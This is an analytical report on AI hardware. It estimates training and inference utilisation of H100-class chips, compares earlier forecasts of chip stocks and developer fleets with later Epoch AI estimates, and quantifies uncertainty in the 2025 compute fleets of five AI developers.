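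*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) splits the losses in Google's TPU fleet in nearly the same way. It counts a job that needs 1,000 chips as scheduled only while all 1,000 are available together. If a job crashes, its work since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress) counts as lost. Under these definitions, a chip can be occupied all day and contribute little.

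MFU follows from the speed at which a model processes text:

MFU = FLOP required per token × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak FLOP/s per chip

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, uses four. Meta's first LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100, which comes to 148 trillion operations per second, or 47% of the chip's 16-bit peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49% for the same run. The difference is probably due to attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, which the factor of six leaves out.

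### Llama 3 405B

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the speed for three configurations:

| GPUs | Length of each text, tokens | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak (MFU) | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% | 22% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% | 20% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% | 19% |

Doubling the number of GPUs lowered MFU by two percentage points. Meta kept the amount of text in each training step constant, so each group of GPUs had half as many texts to work on. Within a group, the GPUs form an assembly line of 16 stages. The later stages wait at the start of a step for the first texts to reach them, and again at the end while the earlier stages finish the backward pass. With fewer texts, the step is shorter, so this waiting takes up a larger share of it. *MegaScale* (2024) reports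 a similar decline at ByteDance on older chips, from 59.1% to 55.2% as the number of GPUs rose to 12,288.

Interruptions were frequent because the GPUs work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all. Over 54 days Meta counted 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and changes to the run. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the other 419.

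Even so, Meta reports that over 90% of the elapsed time was spent on useful training. If that held for the 54 days, the run lost at most 130 hours, or an average of 17 minutes per interruption. Quick restarts therefore mattered more than avoiding failures. With 90% of the time productive and an MFU of 41%, the assigned GPUs delivered about 37% of their 16-bit peak, or 18% of their 8-bit peak.

The Llama 3 run provides little evidence about the assigned share. Meta used only two thirds of the cluster's GPUs, which numbered about 24,000, for this model. The rest probably ran other jobs or served as spares. If they had been idle instead, the whole cluster would have delivered about 25% of its 16-bit peak.

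### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. The calculation uses the 37 billion active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supplies the other inputs, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours:

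6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s) = 327 TFLOP/s per GPU

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same 8-bit and 16-bit peaks. Utilization works out to 33% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, the main stage of training, while the GPU-hours also include two later stages. Counting only the 2.664 million GPU-hours used for pre-training raises the calculated speed to 343 TFLOP/s, or 35% of the 16-bit peak.

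DeepSeek's engineers measured a higher speed of 385 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 38.9% on the 16-bit peak (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The difference comes from attention. The paper puts the full cost of training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the factor of six, and using 250 billion reproduces the measured speed almost exactly. The paper also gives an MFU of 43.7% under a convention that counts the whole table of attention scores, including the half that the model doesn't need. The published MFU for a single run can therefore range from 33% to 44%, depending on which operations the author counts.

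DeepSeek's pre-training total equals 14.8 times the 180,000 GPU-hours it quotes per trillion tokens, so the company may have calculated the total from the speed of a smoothly running cluster, without counting interruptions. If so, the GPU-hours can be used to calculate the MFU but not the productive share.

### Matching the number format

DeepSeek did most of the model's large multiplications in FP8, so its speed should be compared with the GPU's 8-bit peak. By that measure, it used no larger a share of the peak than Llama 3 did. FP8 speeds up the multiplications but leaves other bottlenecks. Zhao and colleagues attribute about 2 seconds of a 19.9-second training step to waiting in the pipeline. Each GPU also reserved up to 20 of its processing blocks for communication, and rescaling the 8-bit numbers took further time outside the fast multiplying circuits.

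A utilisation figure is only meaningful with the peak it refers to. For one H100 running for a year at DeepSeek-V3's speed, the calculation can go three ways:

| Peak capacity | Utilisation | Result, FLOP | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.12 × 10²² (16-bit) | 33% (of 16-bit peak) | 1.0 × 10²² | Correct |
| 6.24 × 10²² (8-bit) | 17% (of 8-bit peak) | 1.0 × 10²² | Correct |
| 6.24 × 10²² (8-bit) | 33% (of 16-bit peak) | 2.1 × 10²² | Twice too high |

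The mistake in the last row is easy to make because developers usually report MFU relative to the 16-bit peak, while Epoch AI's H100e is based on the 8-bit peak. Dean assumes an MFU of 40% in his forecast, which is close to what both runs achieved relative to the 16-bit peak but about double what they achieved relative to the 8-bit peak.

### The range across other training runs

Published MFUs vary widely, even among runs on well-connected chips. Wongpanich and colleagues cite an MFU of 72% for a model with 500 billion parameters on 1,024 TPUs, after Google rearranged the work so that the chips calculated while data was still arriving. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median MFUs of 19% to 21%, measured against the 16-bit peak, for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on up to 400 H100s. These medians exclude pauses for saving and testing. With a small model, each chip has little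 work to do between exchanges of data, and developers have less reason to spend months tuning the software.

Some of the apparent loss arises because a GPU's advertised peak can differ from the speed it can actually reach. In *LLMQ* (2025), a single large matrix multiplication, which is close to the ideal job for a GPU, reached only three quarters of the advertised peak on NVIDIA's L40S. The same kind of test slightly exceeded the advertised peak on two consumer GPUs. Two fleets with equal H100e can therefore have different maximum achievable speeds, even before any network or software losses.

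### A day of answering users

Inference needs no backward pass, so each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 74 billion operations for DeepSeek-V3. The chips first process the user's whole prompt at once (prefill), then generate the answer one token at a time (decoding).

In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, DeepSeek's service used an average of 226.75 servers and a maximum of 278, each with eight H800s, according to company figures reported in Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The average was 82% of the maximum, so a developer that kept enough chips for the busiest hour all day would have had an average of 18% to spare. Those chips weren't necessarily idle, because DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, according to its post, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud reproduces.

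The servers in use were far from their arithmetic peak. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the speed per GPU for each stage. The last row of the table instead divides the day's 434 billion processed tokens by the average number of GPUs:

| Stage | Tokens per second per GPU | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 4,026 | 298 | 15% |
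| Decoding | 1,850 | 137 | 7% |
| Whole service | 2,770 | 205 | 10% |

The true shares are somewhat higher because the table leaves out attention. The table also excludes 342 billion input tokens that the chips did not need to process again because DeepSeek had stored the earlier results. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) includes these tokens in its figure of 73,700 input tokens per second per server. Using that figure would more than double the apparent prefill utilisation, to 34%.

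At the speeds in the table, the day's tokens would have occupied about 765 GPUs for prefill and 1,050 for decoding, a total within 0.2% of the reported average of 1,814. The speeds must therefore be averages over all the hours in service, including quiet moments, so the 10% already includes the productive share.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports higher speeds from a test under steady load, which ran an open-source copy of the system on 96 H100s with prompts of 2,000 tokens. If its speeds apply separately to the servers for each stage, as DeepSeek's do, they come to 24% of the 8-bit peak for prefill and 10% for decoding. Real traffic is less regular, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

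### Why writing text leaves the circuits waiting

An H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. In 8-bit format, each parameter takes up one byte, and generating a token takes only two operations per parameter. A chip generating a single answer would therefore spend almost all its time reading parameters and use about 0.3% of its peak.

Developers get around this by generating many answers at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. About 295 simultaneous answers would keep the circuits of an H100 busy. Prefill gets the same benefit from a single long prompt because the chip can process its tokens together. Mixture-of-experts models need far more answers at a time. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the average expert receives one token in 32, and it would take about 9,400 simultaneous answers to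 give each expert 295 tokens.

Some of the reading can't be shared. The chips store intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation and must read them again for each new token. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes memory speed the main limit. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per stored token, or 0.7 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, or 5.2 gigabytes for the same conversation.

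Users also want fast replies, which limits how many answers a chip can write together. SemiAnalysis measured the trade-off for DeepSeek R1, a model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*:

| GPU | Tokens per second per GPU when each user gets 50 per second | Highest speed measured | Ratio |
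|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | 1,376 | 5% |
| H200 | 982 | 2,965 | 33% |
| B300 | 1,779 | 15,868 | 11% |

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic peak and count as one H100e each, but at this reply speed the H200 processes 13 times as many tokens, probably because its memory is larger and faster. The model takes up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit format and an eight-GPU H100 server has only 640, so the model has to span several servers with slower links between them.

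DeepSeek's own users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, less than half the speed in this test. A company that promises fast replies may therefore have lower utilisation than DeepSeek's 10%, unless it has better hardware or software.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. This combines training with inference, and Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of generating answers as a critical bottleneck.

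DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a model trains once on every token it writes. Each token takes two operations per parameter to write, at 7% of the 8-bit peak, and six to train on, at 17%:

8 ÷ (2 ÷ 0.07 + 6 ÷ 0.17) ≈ 12.5%

If the developer discards three quarters of the tokens and trains only on the rest, the figure falls to about 9%. Time spent waiting for the longest answers to finish would lower both figures. Utilisation estimates based on pre-training runs such as Llama 3's and DeepSeek-V3's are therefore likely to be too high for a developer that spends much of its training budget on reinforcement learning.

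### From single runs to a whole fleet

The published runs are a favourable sample, because developers tune their largest jobs most carefully and tend to write about the successful ones. They also cover only a small part of developers' computing. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs provide 17.9 million GPU-hours a year, and the official training of DeepSeek-V3 used 16% of them. The company excludes earlier research and experiments from its training total.

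Google's study covers a fleet but omits its overall utilisation for proprietary reasons. Wongpanich and colleagues find that scheduling goodput, the counterpart of the assigned share, exceeded 95% for jobs of every size. This is encouraging, but a figure for each job size can hardly include chips that had no job. Google may also leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

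Its more useful findings are that training jobs had a higher productive share than serving jobs, whose demand rises and falls with users, and that new types of chip tended to start with low efficiency and improve as engineers adapted the software. A fleet that quadruples in a year consists mostly of recent additions, so a fast-growing developer may use a smaller share of its peak than one of stable size with equally skilled engineers.

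One million H100e running all year have a peak capacity of 6.24 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The three factors then give the following range:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned share | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Productive share | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| MFU on the 8-bit peak | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Share of peak delivered | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| Delivered FLOP per year | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 7.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

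The low MFU fits a fleet used mainly for inference and small experiments, and the high MFU fits one devoted to large, well-tuned training runs. The central value assumes an even split between inference at 10% and training at about 18%. It counts some idle time in inference twice, but correcting this would raise the delivered share only from 11% to 12%.

These inputs are judgements based mostly on operating data from GPUs of the H100's generation, so newer chips could fall outside the range. A fleet averaging one million H100e would deliver roughly 3 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. The central figure, about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 190 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta budgeted for pre-training Llama 3 405B.

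## Estimates published in 2024 and 2025, checked against later figures

Most of the five developers have never published a count of their running chips, so outsiders cannot check the estimates for 2024 and 2025 against actual counts. They can, however, compare older estimates with newer ones for the same date. In October 2024, Epoch AI estimated how many chips the large technology companies owned. Dean's April 2025 estimate for the AI 2027 scenario covered the world's stock of AI chips and who was using them.

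The later figures are also estimates, and some come from the same revenue reports as the earlier ones, so agreement between them only weakly confirms the earlier ones. A large disagreement is more informative because at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### The count of October 2024

The 2024 count used a simpler version of the method behind the current estimates for Google and Meta. NVIDIA reported $111 billion of data-centre revenue from February 2022 to July 2024. Epoch AI attributed 80–85% of this, or about $90 billion, to AI chips and the rest to networking equipment. It treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100 costing $10,000–15,000 and every later one as an H100 costing $20,000–40,000. This gave roughly 3 million H100e, which it divided among the large buyers by their shares of NVIDIA's revenue. The largest buyer's estimated share ranged from 12% to 25%, so the interval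 for that company's fleet spanned at least a factor of two.

Epoch AI later built a quarterly series of chip sales. The January 2026 version adds up to 2.6 million H100e from NVIDIA by the end of June 2024, or about 2.9 million by the end of July. That is very close to the old figure, but both calculations start from the same revenue and use nearly the same price. The geometric midpoint of the 2024 price range is about $28,000 per H100, the same as that of the newer model's range for Hopper GPUs in 2024 ($25,000 to $32,000). The agreement therefore shows that splitting the sales by chip model made little difference, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the price.

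For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI used reports from two research firms. One of them, SemiAnalysis, reported in September 2024 that Google was running "millions" of TPUs on over 1 GW of power. Assuming that the whole fleet was as efficient as the TPU v4, this came to about 650,000 H100e. The later series also gives about 650,000 for the end of that month. The match is partly a coincidence, because the earlier figure covers chips in operation and uses 16-bit speeds, while the later one covers sales, uses 8-bit speeds and leaves out every TPU made before October 2022.

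The change of units makes little difference here. Switching to 8 bits halves the TPU v4's H100e value, but v4s make up so little of the later series that counting them at 16 bits would raise the total only to about 690,000. The missing older TPUs could affect the total more.

The 2024 count also included only NVIDIA's and Google's chips, because there was no public evidence then that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft had deployed their own designs at large scale. The later series includes about half a million H100e from Amazon, AMD and Huawei for the first half of 2024. Half of that is Amazon's, so the 2024 count probably understated Amazon's fleet.

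### The world's stock of chips

Dean forecast the world total from chip production. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and output to grow 1.65 times a year, limited by the supply of fast memory and of the packaging that joins it to the processor. Together these would multiply the total by about 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean calls this part of the forecast "uncertain but informed" and gives no intervals.

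The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later estimates. The last column shows chips sold a quarter earlier, which is roughly what would have been running.

| Date | Dean, million H100e | Later estimate, sold | Later estimate, sold a quarter earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 16 |

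The figures for March 2025 agree to within about 4%, but only because the two series happened to cross around then. Dean's starting estimate was too high, and the growth forecast from there was too slow.

Nearly all of the excess dates from before 2024. For 2024 production, the forecast has 3 million H100e from NVIDIA and 2 million from everyone else, close to the later series' 3.3 million and 2.0 million. For 2023, the two sources roughly agree on NVIDIA's output (1.2 million in the forecast and 1.1 million in the later series), but Dean added 0.8 million from other makers, mostly TPUs, while the later series has only 0.2 million TPUs.

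The forecast also assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023, equivalent to more than 6 million A100s. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 730,000 A100s and A800s (a version for China) in 2022. The later series has no data from before 2022 and covers only NVIDIA and Google before 2024, so its figure of 1.6 million for the end of 2023 is too low, though probably not by 2.4 million.

### Growth of 2.25 or 3.3 times a year

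Epoch AI calculated in its later series that computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This rate is not directly comparable with Dean's forecast of 2.25, because it comes from a trend fitted to the chips sold each quarter, while Dean's rate is for the total stock after March 2025. The fitted trend also includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew at a rate of roughly six times a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that these additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

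Dean expected production to rise 2.2-fold, from 5 million H100e in 2024 to 11 million in 2025. The later estimates imply a 2.5-fold rise, from 5.3 million to about 13 million, so Dean slightly underestimated the growth.

The forecast error is larger for the stock, which was forecast to grow 2.1-fold in 2025 but grew 2.9-fold in the later estimates. Most of this gap comes from the forecast's starting stock of 8.5 million. Adding the forecast's 11 million to a stock of 6.9 million instead would have given 2.6-fold growth.

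The forecast may fall further short in 2026. If buyers receive 2.5 times as much computing capacity as in 2025, they will add about 33 million H100e, bringing the total to 53 million, compared with the forecast of 40 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of 20 million would grow to about 52 million.

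### Five developers at the end of 2024

Dean gives fleet sizes for OpenAI and Anthropic directly and a cluster size for xAI. For Google and Meta, the forecast assigns 30% of each company's chips to developing advanced AI. The table compares these figures with those Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Developer | Dean, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e | 90% interval | Earlier figure relative to later |
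|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 20% higher |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 72% higher |
| Google's AI laboratory | 535,000 | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 27% higher |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 330,000 | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 33% higher |
| xAI | 200,000 | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 1% lower |

The OpenAI comparison is the best test because the later figure is based on the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed in January 2026, nine months after the forecast. Dean used reports of OpenAI's costs, which implied an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024, and assumed that much of the growth came late in the year. The alternative 2026 estimate, based on cloud spending, is 506,000 H100e. The forecast is higher than one later estimate and lower than the other, but within the intervals of both. Dean's average of 250,000 H100s gives an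 annual peak capacity for 2024 of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.3 × 10²⁸ from the power figures.

Dean's estimate of 360,000 H100e for Anthropic is the clear miss, probably because it counted a data centre that was still under construction. Dean attributed much of that capacity to a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had "recently added". Those chips would provide 262,000 H100e, more than the later median estimate for Anthropic's entire fleet.

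Sales figures suggest that the cluster can't have been complete. In the January 2026 series, Amazon received 500,000 Trainium2s in 2024 and a total of 2.5 million by the end of 2025. Amazon then announced that it had deployed only 1.4 million. If the 2024 figure was too high by the same proportion, Amazon received about 280,000 Trainium2s that year for all purposes.

Anthropic's cloud bills also suggest that the forecast was too high. At the estimated 2024 price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, the forecast 360,000 H100e would have cost $6.1 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of those bills that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. If its fleet then grew exponentially to the 1.19 million H100e estimated for December 2025, it passed 360,000 around the end of April 2025. The forecast was about four months early, which at that growth rate made it more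 than 70% too high.

For Google and Meta, the forecast started from owned chips and made no deduction for those still waiting for installation:

| End of 2024 | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Owned fleet, Dean | 1.8 million | 1.1 million |
| Owned fleet, Epoch AI | 1.36 million | 829,000 |
| Operational fleet, Epoch AI | 960,000 | 562,000 |
| Laboratory's share, Dean | 30% | 30% |
| Laboratory's share, Epoch AI | 44% | 45% |

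The forecast's figures for both owned fleets are above the later 90% intervals. Its figures for the laboratories are much closer to the later estimates because it also gave them a smaller share of the fleets. Google's laboratory would have had 290,000 H100e with 30% of the operational fleet, and Meta's would have had 170,000, both well below the later medians. It isn't clear which shares are more accurate, since the later ones are largely guesses.

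Dean's overestimate of Google's owned fleet seems to be in the older chips. Dean estimated that Google gained 1 million H100e in 2024. The later series has a gain of 730,000 from TPUs that year, and Google's purchases from NVIDIA would bring the total close to 1 million. For the start of 2024, Dean chose a value near the middle of an earlier Epoch AI range of 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e. The later series has 210,000 H100e of TPUs by then, and a share of about 8% of NVIDIA's sales would add 110,000. Unless Google still had a great many TPUs from before October 2022, the true figure was near the bottom of that range or below it.

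The match for xAI also depends on two differences that cancel out. The forecast counts all 200,000 chips in a cluster at Colossus, while Epoch AI estimates that only about 167,000 of them were running but adds 34,000 H100e of rented capacity.

xAI and Anthropic show when it makes sense to infer a developer's fleet from its largest site. Colossus held about 80% of xAI's computing capacity, so an estimator who knew only that site would have come close. For OpenAI, Dean mentions one cluster of about 100,000 H100s, barely a quarter of the later fleet estimate. And Anthropic's main site would have given a number above the whole fleet, because the chips weren't all there yet.

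### Forecasts for 2025

Dean also forecast how many chips the large owners would gain in 2025, mostly from the spending plans they had announced. Later estimates exist for three of them:

| Owner | Forecast gain in 2025, H100e | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Meta | 1.6 million | 1.5 million |
| xAI | 1.3 million | 390,000 |

xAI had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers for the year. SpaceX's filings put the capital expenditure of its whole AI business at $12.7 billion. xAI therefore spent less than half of what it had announced and gained less than a third of the forecast chips. The two Colossus sites had 1.39 million H100e by June 2026, slightly less than the forecast implied for December 2025. The plan was real, but it ran at least half a year late.

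The forecast for Google was too low because TPUs turned out to be much cheaper than expected. Dean assumed $44 billion of spending at $20,000 per H100e. Later estimates suggest that Google spent around $30 billion on TPUs and NVIDIA hardware, or about $8,300 per H100e. The forecast price covers complete servers, but even Google's entire server budget of at most $55 billion works out to only about $15,000 per H100e gained. Google's extra 1.4 million H100e would explain most of the difference between the 11 million forecast for the world and the 13 million in later estimates.

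The later figure for Google is uncertain, however, because it depends on a January 2026 revision that raised Epoch AI's estimate of TPU computing power by 36%. If that revision was a mistake and affected 2025 evenly, Google gained about 2.9 million H100e, and the forecast was a quarter too low instead of two fifths.

The forecast for the leading AI company, which Dean modelled on OpenAI, came closer. The forecast was an average of 1 million H100e over 2025, or 6.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of annual peak capacity. The later estimate for OpenAI is 898,000 H100e and 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if its fleet grew exponentially. If the fleet instead doubled in the last quarter, the average was about 750,000 H100e, and the forecast was a third too high. The forecast was based on spending of $12.5 billion, less than the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud computing. OpenAI seems to have spent more than forecast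 and received fewer chips.

### How much the comparison says about calibration

Estimates are well calibrated if their 90% intervals contain the truth about nine times in ten. Dean's forecast can't be tested this way because it gave no intervals for these fleets. Four of its five developer figures for the end of 2024 fall inside the later intervals, but four of the five are also too high, by 20% to 72%. This suggests that the forecast tended to count chips too early in general, and wasn't just unlucky with one company.

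The estimators also didn't work independently. Dean used Epoch AI's ranges for the start of 2024, and Epoch AI thanks Dean for feedback on its May 2026 essay about developers' computing capacity. The October 2024 count and the current ownership estimates both use NVIDIA's statement that cloud companies accounted for about 45% of its data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2024. Epoch AI has since added many other disclosures, but comparing the old and new estimates would not reveal an error in the evidence they share.

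In its January 2026 data, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. Soon afterward, Amazon announced that it had deployed 1.4 million, a rare case of a company publishing its own figure so soon after an estimate. Both figures can be right only if at least 600,000 more chips were waiting to be installed. Epoch AI gave no numerical interval, and its stated confidence was probably too high.

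The forecast's errors suggest roughly how wide its intervals should have been. For the end of 2024, four months before publication, a factor of 1.4 in either direction would have covered four of the five developers, while covering Anthropic would have required 1.7. For 2025, a factor of 1.4 covers OpenAI's average fleet and Meta's gain, but the forecast was off by a factor of 1.6 for Google's gain and more than 3 for xAI's. A forecast based on an announced plan therefore needs a much wider interval than an estimate of chips already delivered, and most of the extra width should allow for late delivery.

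## What the five estimates share and where their uncertainty comes from

The estimates for the five developers start from different evidence but use the same unit, so we can compare them. In the table below, the year-end rate is based on the December fleet, and annual peak capacity is based on the average fleet of 2025. Both are given in 8-bit operations.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Year-end rate, FLOP per year | Annual peak capacity for 2025, FLOP |
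|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.09 × 10²⁹ | 5.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9 × 10²⁸ | 5.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |
| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |

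The annual figure for xAI uses the opening dates of its clusters, and the other four assume steady growth.

Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100e in December and an annual capacity of about 2.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s were running worldwide at that date, so the five used about 38% of the total.

### Which input causes the most uncertainty

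Most of these estimates are products of several uncertain inputs. If the inputs are independent, their variances on a logarithmic scale (the squares of their standard deviations, σ) add up. For a lognormal input, σ follows directly from the 90% interval. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle, or 3.29 apart, so

σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29

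For DeepMind, the intervals that Epoch AI publishes for each input give:

| Input | 90% interval | σ | σ² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's owned fleet | 4.25–5.85 million H100e | 0.097 | 0.009 | 12% |
| Share of those chips running | 55–88% | 0.143 | 0.020 | 25% |
| DeepMind's share of the running chips | 32–67% | 0.225 | 0.050 | 63% |
| All three | | 0.283 | 0.080 | 100% |

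The published interval for DeepMind's fleet has a σ of 0.282, so the three inputs account for essentially all of it.

The estimate of DeepMind's share combines two guesses, one for its part of Google Cloud's computing and one for its part of Google's internal computing. They contribute about equally to the uncertainty because the internal part covers more of DeepMind's chips, but the cloud part has a wider range, spanning a factor of three rather than two. Epoch AI also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two guesses, which accounts for about a third of the variance in DeepMind's share.

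By the same method, about 81% of the variance in the Anthropic estimate comes from the power figure and 19% from the conversion from megawatts to chips. For the chips that Meta's laboratory uses from Meta's own fleet, 72% of the variance comes from the laboratory's share of the fleet, 15% from the size of the fleet and 13% from the deployment lag.

The uncertainty in OpenAI's estimate is more evenly spread. About 42% of the variance comes from not knowing whether its gigawatts mean IT power or total power, 27% from other possible errors in the power figure, and 31% from the conversion to chips. Rounding contributes less than 1%. These percentages are approximate because the uncertainty about IT versus total power isn't lognormal.

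The overhead factor for IT equipment outside the servers would produce an error of 29% on its own. That would leave almost no room in OpenAI's published interval for the deployment lag, to which Epoch AI attributes errors of about 17% in either direction. If the two errors were separate, the upper end of the interval would be 1.9 times the lower end, but the published ratio is 1.7. The 17% therefore probably already includes the overhead factor.

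The xAI model adds its uncertain parts instead of multiplying them, so their variances have to be calculated in H100e. The second cluster at Colossus 2 accounts for roughly three quarters of the total variance, and rented chips account for the rest. This split assumes that, if the cluster was partly running, the share running was equally likely to be any value up to about 70%.

Removing the largest source of variance shows how much one disclosure could help:

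| Developer | Most useful disclosure | Upper end ÷ lower end now | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether its gigawatts mean IT power | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Its share of Google's running chips | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Its IT power | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its share of Meta's running chips | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| xAI | When the second Colossus 2 cluster started | 1.3 | 1.2 |

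Of the five estimates, the one for Anthropic would gain the most precision from a single additional number, which the company's prospectus omits. An exact count of the chips Google owns would lower DeepMind's ratio only from 2.5 to 2.4.

### How certain the ranking is

The same σ values give the probability that one fleet was larger than another. If the errors are independent,

P(A larger than B) = Φ[ln(median A ÷ median B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

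where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. For OpenAI and DeepMind, the logarithm is 0.096 and the square root is 0.329. Their ratio is 0.29, which corresponds to 62%. Allowing for the long lower tail of OpenAI's interval reduces this to about 60%.

| Comparison | Ratio of medians | Probability that the first was larger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 1.10 | 60% |
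| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.46 | 92% |
| OpenAI and Meta's laboratory | 1.75 | 95% |
| DeepMind and Anthropic | 1.33 | 79% |
| DeepMind and Meta's laboratory | 1.59 | 87% |
| Anthropic and Meta's laboratory | 1.19 | 68% |
| Meta's laboratory and xAI | 1.57 | 92% |

There is about a 56% chance that OpenAI had the largest of the five fleets, and about a 36% chance that DeepMind did. This is consistent with Epoch AI's launch post, which describes OpenAI as possibly leading by a narrow margin and xAI as "probably fifth".

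Epoch AI is more confident about Anthropic, which it places "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". The intervals alone don't justify this, since they give a 92% chance that Anthropic was behind at all and only about a 72% chance that its fleet was less than four fifths the size of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's other reasons are that OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025 and had a reported cloud bill more than twice as large.

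The ranking for the whole year differs slightly from December's. OpenAI's average fleet was only 2–3% larger than DeepMind's, so either company is almost equally likely to have had the larger fleet. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain, with a probability of about 98%, because Anthropic started the year much further behind.

The 98% probability assumes steady growth. It falls to about 90% if OpenAI's fleet doubled in the last quarter. Anthropic's growth during 2025 is easier to check because its accounts break down spending within the year. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and 68% of this fell in the second half. Steady growth between the two year-end estimates would put 70% of the year's capacity in the second half, which matches the spending well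 if prices were stable. The Korea Times also reports that the spending was three times that of 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024. This is close to the $2.5 billion used to estimate Anthropic's fleet at the start of 2025.

### Errors that move together

All of these probabilities assume that the errors in the estimates are independent. They aren't, because Epoch AI uses some of the same evidence for several developers. The ranking of two developers is more certain if their errors tend to go in the same direction, because the errors partly cancel in the comparison, and less certain if they tend to go in opposite directions.

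The clearest case is OpenAI's April 2026 memo to its investors. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, describes how OpenAI compared its own power figures with its estimate for Anthropic.
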